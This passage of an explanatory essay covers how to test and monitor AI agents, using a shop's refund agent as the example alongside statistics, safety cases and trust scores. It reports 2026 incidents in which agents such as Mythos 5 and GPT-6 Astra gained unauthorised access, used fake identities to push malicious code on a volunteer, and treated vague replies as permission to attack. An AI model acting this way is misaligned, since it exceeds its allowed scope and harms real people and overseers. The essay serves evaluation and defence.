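The logs were also imperfect evidence. According to noze's summary of the investigation, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. For the refund agent, the payment provider's records are a safer way to check whether money moved, since the agent's own account could be wrong.

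OpenAI limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reports. But the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The outside report is therefore strong evidence about that week, but less so about how the problem developed. METR did state that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except in the cases marked in the report.

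OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident. If so, customers face a lower risk than the incident suggests, but outsiders would need to test those guardrails to confirm the claim. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months.

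#### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts, and within a day it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be working in a closed environment run by an outside company, but a setup error had left the environment connected to the internet.

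Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six were affected, or about one in 23,500. Reports of such failures don't usually include a total. But this total may include many runs in which the model had no practical opportunity to reach a real target. If only 600 runs had offered that opportunity, the failure rate would be 1%.

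Six runs are also too few to describe a typical failure. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The speed of the search matters more for other companies. Anthropic apparently already had the records it needed but had not checked them for this kind of failure until another company's incident prompted it to.

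#### AISI's 122 runs

The third disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given agents internet access to see what they could do with the resources available to a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
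|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

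Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted limits. AISI notes that the faulty prompt doesn't explain everything, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

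The instructions named some systems as out of scope, but OpenAI points out that they also didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. An employee would probably know that a training exercise doesn't permit deceiving strangers. AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well would have a similar understanding.

### The same behaviour in a simulation

In September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet with simulated people. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed supply-chain attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. By contrast, in OpenAI's own earlier test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's report as quoted in Socket's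 *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Any unsanctioned action | 2.9% (1 of 35) | No published rate |
| AISI, simulation | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

A company would conclude that Astra was the safer model if it read only OpenAI's result, and the opposite if it read only AISI's. Both results can be correct because OpenAI and AISI tested the models in different situations and counted different things.

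The 29.2% isn't directly comparable with the 8% of live runs (10 of 122) that contained unsanctioned actions, because the live figure includes attempts, while the simulated one includes only completed attacks. The difference therefore doesn't show that agents behave worse in simulations or that newer models are worse. The real volunteer refused the malicious code, so the live supply-chain attack rate was zero by the simulation's standard.

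The starting points differed too. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that in the simulation, AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. This puts the model near the point where an agent might start looking for a forbidden route, which helps in studying that decision but would probably raise the rate.

Simulated people's replies can also affect a test's result. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval. A real supervisor would probably have refused, but a busy employee might also send a vague reply, so the test found a weakness that could matter in real use.

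AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that detects signs of a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can be hurt, or behave better because it suspects it is being tested.

The simulation is still the better basis for comparing models, because Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5 faced the same kind of situation and AISI could change the instructions and run it again. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack. The live runs showed that an agent would attempt such an attack on real people. AISI says information from past incidents helped it assess models in this way, but that nobody yet has a good method for finding failures that haven't occurred before.

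It is hard to keep a test realistic once testers close off the outside world. AISI's next major test, published in December 2026, placed models in a simulated company network with no internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 runs. But the network had no real users, cloud services or security team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show how often the model would succeed against real companies.

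### Collecting better evidence from use

The 2026 incidents are weak evidence of how often a refund agent will misbehave, because a refund agent has no reason to break into another company's systems. They do show why the shop should check that its test refund tool can't reach the real payment account. The shop can then introduce the agent in steps that limit the damage it can do and produce better records than complaints do.

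#### Running the agent without letting it act

The shop can run the agent in what is often called shadow mode, giving it copies of real requests while employees continue to handle the originals. The agent can look up orders and propose a decision, but the refund tool only records the refund it would have issued.

Suppose the agent and the employees decide the same 2,000 requests and disagree on 100. A senior employee reviews the disagreements without knowing who made which decision, and finds the agent wrong in 70 and the employee wrong in 30. The agent's error rate is then at least 3.5%. It could be higher, because the agent and the employee may have made the same mistake in some of the other 1,900. The shop should therefore also review a random sample of those.

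Shadow mode works best for decisions that need only one message. If the agent would have asked for the order number but the employee asks for a photo, the customer sends a photo, and the shop never sees how the agent's conversation would have continued. Shadow mode also reveals little about adaptive attackers, because they react to the employee's replies rather than the agent's.

#### Releasing the agent in stages

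The next step is to let the agent act on a small share of requests, perhaps 1%, and raise the share if the agent does well. If the shop picks these requests at random, the agent and the employees get a similar mix of simple and hard ones, which avoids the misleading comparison in the earlier table. The shop should decide beforehand what error rate would end the trial.

Many of the surveyed teams started with employees, which limits harm. But employees aren't a random sample of customers, since they know the shop's vocabulary and have little reason to trick the agent. A small first stage will also usually miss rare mistakes, as a few repeated runs do.

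Each change of model needs its own testing stage. Some teams told Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues in interviews that they ran old models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent.

#### Monitoring and random checks

A monitor that flags suspicious runs can flag correct ones and miss failures, so estimating the error rate also requires checking a sample of unflagged runs. Suppose a shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds and the monitor flags 200, of which 60 turn out to be wrong. Counting only those 60 gives an error rate of 0.6%. The shop then checks a random 500 of the 9,800 unflagged refunds and finds 5 wrong, which suggests that about 98 of the unflagged refunds are wrong. The estimated total is 158 wrong refunds, or 1.6%.

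Two of the interviewed teams used roughly the same process. A model judged the answers, and experts checked those it rated with low confidence, plus a random sample of those it rated with high confidence.

OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Without random checks, this could mean either that Astra behaved better or that it misbehaved in ways the monitor was less likely to notice. Testing both models on the same tasks rules out differences in workload, but not differences in how easily the monitor detects their failures.

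A monitor also has to catch problems quickly. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and its security team noticed on 28 July through general network monitoring. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and is now building monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The shop has a similar problem, because its agent could issue a hundred more wrong refunds before anyone finds the first one the next morning.

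#### What human review hides

If an employee approves every refund before the agent sends it, the shop's records show the combined performance of the agent and the employee. Suppose 5% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong and employees catch four out of five of the errors. About 1% of the refunds customers receive will be wrong. A manager who sees that figure may decide that the agent no longer needs supervision, and the error rate would then rise to 5%.

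The attempted supply-chain attack in AISI's live runs shows the same difficulty with a more serious outcome. The malicious code never got into the project because a volunteer refused it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, so the lack of harm is not evidence that the agent behaved safely.

The shop can separate the agent's contribution from the employees' by saving each proposal before an employee changes it. It can also insert deliberately wrong refunds through test accounts and measure what share the employees catch. That share may fall as the agent improves, since people who have approved 300 correct refunds in a row may stop reading closely. If the shop later drops the approval step, it should keep reviewing a random sample of refunds, because customers who were overpaid are unlikely to report it.

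## How much a passed test suite can prove

An agent can pass every test and every random check for a year and still issue a wrong refund the next day. Dijkstra (1970) described the same limit for computer programs in *Notes on Structured Programming*: tests can reveal that a program has bugs, but they can't prove that it has none.

Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and although one multiplication took only tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that nobody can convincingly show that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, so programmers have to use its internal structure. They can do this with ordinary refund code by reading it. Nobody can yet read the billions of numbers inside a language model and work out how it will respond to every message, so testers have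 to treat it largely as a black box.

A tester can use a sample of runs to calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but statistics can't show that bugs are absent.

### The rule of three

Suppose the refund agent has a chance p of failing on a request drawn at random from those that customers send. If the runs are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would be unlikely, which by convention means a 5% chance:

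(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. By this rule, 300 clean runs support a claim that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests. A claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 requests needs about 300,000 clean runs.

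The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 runs at most 5% of the time. It is easily mistaken for the chance that the failure rate is below 1%. The same 300 runs support a bound of 0.23% at 50% confidence and 1.5% at 99%, so a bound is hard to interpret without its confidence level.

One failure in n runs raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs. The shop would have needed about 474 runs to support the 1% claim despite one failure. It should choose the number of runs in advance, because a tester who can stop at any time may stop just after a lucky streak.

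### Failures too rare to test for

Testing requires many more runs when a failure could kill someone. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

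That calculation assumes perfect driving. To estimate a failure rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe about 96 failures, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the death rate of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more miles because they fail less often. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock found that a few million injury-free miles would be enough to support a claim about injuries.

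Aviation has even stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run more than a million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for one failure would still be 114 years.

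Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in real use but can process them quickly in a test. A flight controller may handle ten inputs a second, and testers can do little to speed that up. The refund agent is closer to the exception. If a simulated run takes a minute and costs ten cents, the shop can do 300,000 runs in 50 hours for $30,000 by running 100 at a time.

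Running many more tests doesn't remove the difficulty, though. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their 1993 paper about these limits and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence in the result then depends more on whether the test software and the grader are correct. In ShellBench, annotators disagreed with 12 of the 198 passes they checked, about 6%. A grader that makes mistakes at that rate would hide far more failures than the one in 100,000 that the shop is looking for.

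*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal numerical limit. The reliability a tester can show depends on the system and on how much evidence the tester can gather. The shop could gather enough to show a rate of one wrong refund in 1,000, but not one in a billion.

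### Sampling requests as customers send them

The rule of three works only if the test requests are a random sample of real ones. The tests must therefore match the system's operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a product's reliability is always specific to an environment. The same operating system may crash often at one site and rarely at another, and they knew of no method for using results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

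Suppose 10% of the shop's customers pay by gift card, but only 3 of its 300 test requests involve one, and the agent passes all 300. Three passes give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate for gift-card orders, because an agent that fails 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing three in a row. Gift-card failures could therefore affect up to 6.3% of all requests, even though the rule of three seemed to put the overall failure rate below 1%.

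The shop can avoid this by drawing test requests at random from its recent records, but a sample from October won't include the January rush of refund requests for unwanted presents. Recent records are also too few for a large test. A shop that gets 200 refund requests a day needs about four years to collect 300,000, so it would have to invent most of the requests for a test of that size, and it can't be sure that invented requests resemble what customers send.

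Public benchmarks do not closely reflect any one shop's customers. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, argue that the main weakness of agent evaluation is now the choice of scenarios rather than metrics. Benchmarks cover a narrower range of situations than real use and often leave out rare events with serious consequences. The researchers propose dividing scenarios into regions, estimating how common and how risky each one is, and weighting the results accordingly.

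If the weights match how often each scenario occurs, the weighted result estimates the average failure rate. If the tester gives extra weight to dangerous scenarios, the result may be more useful for managing risk, but it no longer estimates that average. A shop could reasonably calculate both, as long as it labels them.

The right weights are hard to find because nobody has a list of every situation an agent will meet. Sample size also limits what a test can prove. After Qi and colleagues added safeguards, two of their 13 systems earned perfect risk-weighted scores on 100 scenarios. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of real use, 100 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

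### Reruns of one task are not new tasks

A tester with 100 tasks can run each one 50 times and report 5,000 runs. If the agent tends to pass some tasks every time and fail others every time, the later runs of a task mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. The usual correction for an average is:

effective runs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of runs and m is the number of runs per task. The within-task correlation, ρ, is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. If ρ is 0.5, the 5,000 runs provide as much information about new tasks as roughly 196 independent runs (5,000/25.5).

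| Runs of each of 100 tasks | Total runs | Effective runs (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 196 |
| No limit | No limit | 200 |

GPT-6 Astra's results in ShellBench imply a correlation of about 0.63, so assuming 0.5 is not extreme. At 0.63, three attempts at each of the 100 tasks give about as much information as 133 independent runs. Astra's 62.5% pass rate therefore has a standard error of about four percentage points as an estimate of its pass rate on new tasks of the same kind.

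The correction is less helpful when every run passes, because the correlation can't be estimated from those results. A cautious tester would count each task once and use 3/100, for an upper bound of 3%. Applying the rule to all 5,000 runs would give 0.06%.

#### Error bars that allow for repeated tasks

One way to calculate valid error bars is to average the runs within each task and then measure how much those averages vary between tasks. Raj and colleagues do this for their consistency measures, assuming that all tasks come from the same distribution and have the same expected consistency. The second assumption seems doubtful, since Astra's results changed between attempts on some tasks and never on others. But the error bars don't depend on it. If the tasks are an independent random sample, the variation between their averages already includes differences in expected consistency.

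Rerunning a test can be very useful for estimating how well a model does on that test's particular questions, because more runs make the estimate more precise. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a guide to evaluation statistics in *New Report*, which calls this benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, or how well the model would do on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars because the test contains only a sample of that set. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider set.

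NIST also used generalized linear mixed models to analyze results from 22 language models. These statistical models estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together, treating the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. They often gave narrower error bars than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data, some of which a tester can check.

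The method can separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of logic questions. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table questions, but they did much better on some of those questions than on others. If the refund agent's results followed the same pattern, the shop would learn more from testing new requests than from rerunning old ones.

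None of these methods can correct for a biased choice of tasks. If the benchmark has no gift-card orders, its error bars describe how the agent would do on other requests without gift cards.

### After a change

Suppose the refund agent fails on the 250th request and a developer corrects its prompt. The 249 earlier passes came from a different configuration. The new prompt may have fixed the failure but broken something else, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit. The only way they could see to gain high confidence in a fix was to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Strictly, then, the count of passes returns to zero after any change to the model, prompt, tools or harness.

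If the shop ignores this and keeps making changes until it gets a clean series, the bound is no longer valid. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs. If the developer makes 14 changes that don't affect the failure rate and runs 300 fresh requests after each one, there's a 51% chance that at least one series will be clean (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The shop would then report a failure rate below 1% for an agent that still fails 1% of the time.

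For ordinary software, engineers developed reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to the times between failures across the whole history of repairs and extend it to the latest version. The models assume that fixes generally work and that testing resembles use. Progress slows down because the most frequent faults tend to appear first, leaving rarer ones for later repairs. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing total testing almost twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

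Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six experimental programs and extended it to aviation's targets. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The shop's target is much easier, but growth models still suit its agent badly because a new model version can change the agent's response to any request, whereas fixing a line of refund code usually leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

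The old tests can still catch regressions after a change. But if the developer used them to write the fix, the shop needs fresh requests to support a new bound.

### Under attack

The rule of three applies to the failure rate averaged over requests in the operational profile, but an attacker doesn't draw requests from that profile. If a certain wording makes the agent send money and occurs in one ordinary request in a million, a test of 300,000 random requests has a 74% chance of missing it, but an attacker can search for it.

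No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%, but only for further scenarios and attacks drawn in the same way. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who invents a new method.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A shop may want to know about rare failures without running 300,000 tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a much smaller set of queries. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether it failed in one attempt. A query that fails once in 50 attempts will usually pass a single test, but its elicitation probability shows that it can still fail.

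The researchers then looked at the most dangerous queries. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. As n grew, −ln Q(n) often fell along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The researchers could therefore fit a line to the points for the ten highest elicitation probabilities and extend it to queries they had not tested.

Suppose the shop tests 100 refund requests many times each. The worst one in ten fails at least 1% of the time, and the worst one in a hundred at least 10% of the time. The values of −ln Q are 4.6 and 2.3, so the logarithm has halved as n grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, the forecast looks like this:

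| Share of requests | Fail at least this often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 10 | 1% | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 10% | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 32% | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 56% | Forecast |

If the shop had run each of the 100 requests only once, it would more likely than not have seen no failures. The forecast would indicate that some of its next 10,000 requests would probably fail more than half the time.

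Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, so the individual results describe older models. In one experiment, they wrote queries that tried to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for these queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

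If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, 3% could mean anything from 0.3% to 30%, which is a wide margin for a shop. The forecast can still help a tester decide where to look more closely, and it's more informative than a test of 900 queries that finds no failures.

The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test queries follow the same pattern as the far rarer ones. If the dangerous cases differ in kind, such as the first orders from a new supplier, the line doesn't predict them. The researchers did not study such shifts or attackers who adapt, and their tests extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude.

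Agents also take more runs to test. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a particular output directly from the model. But an agent's wrong refund results from many steps, so the shop would have to rerun each request and count the failures. Running 100 requests 500 times each would take 50,000 runs, and 500 runs of a request that fails one time in a thousand would often show no failures.

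### Evidence from before the test

The shop may have reasons to trust the agent before testing it. For example, the same supplier's agents may have worked well in other shops. Bayesian statistics can include such evidence by using it to set a starting probability for each possible failure rate, then updating those probabilities with the test results.

Suppose the shop thinks it equally likely that the agent fails on one request in 100 and on one in 100,000. After 300 clean runs, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 95%. But if the two possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, the same runs raise it only to 57%, because an agent with either rate would usually pass. In that case, the shop could be confident in the lower rate after the test only if it was almost as confident before.

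Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result for software in general. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. After 300 runs without a failure, the chance of another 300 without one is therefore about 50%, and the chance of another 3,000 is about 9%.

A developer's record helps less than people might expect. If all eight of a supplier's earlier agents succeeded, and the shop starts with no opinion about the supplier, the same approach gives the ninth a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, where n is the number of earlier successes, or 90%. This also assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. They concluded that combining a good record with a long test without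 failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

The same argument has come up over self-driving cars. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who reworked the driving calculation argues that nobody develops a car without taking many precautions, so it makes more sense to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The researcher concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that how confident we can be after safe driving depends heavily on how confident we were before it.

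### Safety cases

One could reply that no field relies on testing alone. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that very high reliability is very difficult to show that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. People still fly because aircraft engineers also rely on design rules, inspections, backup systems and long experience with similar machines.

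The reply is right, but software offers fewer of these supports. Engineers can build a bridge to carry twice its expected load and be fairly sure it will carry the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of load, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than when some quantity gets too large. An agent that handles a long, angry message correctly may still fail on a short, polite one.

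An agent's developer can make a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, gives a useful principle for this. Engineers should design a system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities they can't measure accurately. The shop can't measure the chance that a future message will trick its agent, so it shouldn't let its largest possible loss depend on that chance.

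Suppose the agent issues 200 refunds a day, averaging $60, and the shop wants to show that wrong refunds won't seriously harm the business. Its case could have these parts:

- **Tests.** The agent handled 300 requests, sampled from recent records, without an error. This supports a rate of wrong refunds below 1%, or about $120 a day.
- **Design limits.** Ordinary code rejects a second refund for the same order and any refund after day 30. It also stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $15,000, so even an attacker who controls the agent completely can't take more than that in a day.
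- **Monitoring.** An employee checks 20 random refunds every evening. If a model update made 10% of refunds wrong, at a cost of about $1,200 a day, the checks would find at least one wrong refund on the first evening 88% of the time, and by the second evening 98.5% of the time.

The tests cover familiar requests, for which the shop has a sample. The spending limit works even when no failure rate is available, as with a new attack. Monitoring guards against changes after the tests. NIST's *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a March 2026 report, describes a growing need for monitoring in addition to evaluations before release. A few lines of ordinary code now enforce the strictest requirement, and a programmer can read and check them as Dijkstra recommended.

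The parts of a safety case can fail together, however. If the order record gives the wrong delivery date, both the agent and the code that checks the date will accept a late refund. A second language model that reviews refunds has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 1% of errors that employees plant at random. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one wrong refund in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini looked at experiments with separately written versions of a program and found that the versions failed together more often than chance would explain, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. If the reviewer misses half of the errors that the agent actually makes, one refund in 200 will be wrong.

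A safety case can also look more rigorous than it is if it lists good practices without showing how much each one reduces failures. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers still did not agree on what they could claim about a system built using IEC 61508's recommended practices. For the refund agent, "we tested extensively and a person is in the loop" has the same weakness. The shop needs to state how many requests it tested, how it chose them, and what share of planted errors the person caught.

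When the evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini think it better to admit this than to overstate the evidence. The developer can then hold the system back, or the people responsible can openly accept a less strict requirement. A shop that can't show a rate of one wrong refund in 100,000 may decide that one in 100 is acceptable when each one costs $60. A hospital whose agent orders medicines would need a much better reason to accept the same error rate.

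## Turning test results into a trust score

A safety case for one refund agent could be twenty pages long. A shop choosing among fifty agents won't read a thousand pages, so it may want a trust score for each one instead.

An agent may also need a trust score when it hands work to another agent. The refund agent, for example, might pass a delivery query to another company's agent. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that such handovers rely entirely on the receiving agent's description of itself. A score can therefore be useful even if it isn't very accurate, because the alternative is often the seller's own description.

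Tests are also better at ranking agents than at measuring how good each one is. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared five evaluation protocols on eight benchmarks, often using only some of the tasks, and found that rankings held up better than absolute scores. A score may therefore be reliable enough for choosing between two agents but not for deciding whether either is good enough.

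### The Princeton average

Rabanser and colleagues combine most of the metrics from their reliability study into one number:

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency and robustness are averages of the study's metrics for those dimensions (the two trajectory metrics count as one), while predictability is just the Brier score. Princeton University publishes these results for GPT-5.5 on the study's two benchmarks:

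| Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall | Safety (kept apart) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The agent's respectable overall score of 0.79 includes a consistency score of 0.61 and a robustness score of 0.95. A buyer who saw only the overall score couldn't tell this agent from one that scored 0.79 on all three components. Most models did well on two of the three robustness tests, so robustness raises nearly every agent's average but does little to distinguish between them.

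An agent can also get a high predictability score when its confidence ratings don't help identify failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 79.5% of runs and reports 79.5% confidence every time. Its Brier score would be 1 − (0.795 × 0.205), or 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5's. On the benchmark where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.8% of runs, a constant 62.8% rating would score 0.77, slightly below the model's actual 0.80.

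The formula doesn't include accuracy, so a refund agent could score a perfect 1.0 while handling only a tenth of requests correctly. It would have to succeed on the same requests every time, fail the rest in the same way, always predict which ones it would fail, and be unaffected by noise and rewording. Anyone who uses this average as a trust score needs to report accuracy beside it.

Rabanser and colleagues also left safety out of the overall score because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. If an agent scored 0.80 on all three parts and caused severe harm in one run out of 100, its safety score would be 0.99, and including it would raise the overall score from 0.80 to 0.85.

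Keeping safety separate doesn't fully solve this, because the safety score depends on how often an agent breaks rules multiplied by the average severity of the violations. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs. For the refund desk, the high-severity violation might be leaking a customer's card details, and the low-severity one might be wording a message carelessly.

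### How weights change the winner

A shop can reverse the ranking of two agents without running any new tests.

| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights | Half the weight on predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Agent A scores higher when all three measures have equal weight, but agent B scores higher when predictability counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. The ranking reverses when the weight on predictability passes about 38%, which isn't far above the one third it has under equal weighting.

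Both sets of weights are reasonable. A shop needs accurate confidence ratings if its employees check only the refunds that the agent is unsure about, but it can do without them if employees check every refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe equal weights as a default and their choice of metrics as partly subjective.

Qi and colleagues go further and refuse to give a single score without a stated use. They report five properties separately: reliability, robustness, safety, social and ethical conduct, and what they call operational integrity, such as recovering from tool failures and staying within budget. If one agent is at least as good as another on all five and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much each property matters for the job. They should do this before seeing the results, because a seller who can pick the weights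 afterwards will often find some that favour its own agent.

### Scores for agents on the market

AgentTrust, which Red Hat described in August 2026, checks whether an agent does what it advertises. Agents often publish an "agent card" that lists their skills. AgentTrust reads the card and writes some requests that fall within the listed skills, some that are clearly outside them, and some that are just outside them. If a weather agent's card lists only current conditions, a question about last winter's snowfall in Boston would be just outside its skills.

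A judging model rates each reply from 0 to 1, and the software then checks which tools the agent called. If the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, the rating for that reply is halved. If it answered a weather question from memory, the rating falls to zero. If it even once used a tool that doesn't match any declared skill, the agent's whole trust score is zero. Red Hat argues that the agent's other results aren't believable after that, since it may have used the hidden tool and then written a perfect refusal.

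That rule is sensible if the software correctly identifies undeclared tools, but it relies on a judging model, which can make mistakes. If the model wrongly flags 2% of legitimate tools, an agent that uses 20 of them would wrongly score zero about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). A developer could also avoid the penalty by writing a card so vague that it covers everything. The score measures whether an agent stays within its declared role, so an agent that declares refunds as its role might still score well if it sends the wrong amounts.

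Red Hat admits that AgentTrust covers only single exchanges, that the judge may share the agent's blind spots, and that agents with dozens of tools are hard to assess. AgentTrust also excludes tool calls that return errors, so the score doesn't measure how the agent handles an order system that is down.

Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V2 Canary*, proposes a score out of 1,000 for agents that sell their work in online marketplaces. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted individually to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It isn't an adopted standard, and it carried an expiry date in September 2026. The points come from five sources:

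| Part of the score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Completing tasks | 300 |
| Honouring payment commitments | 300 |
| Handling long tasks | 150 |
| Proving its identity | 150 |
| Safety | 100 |

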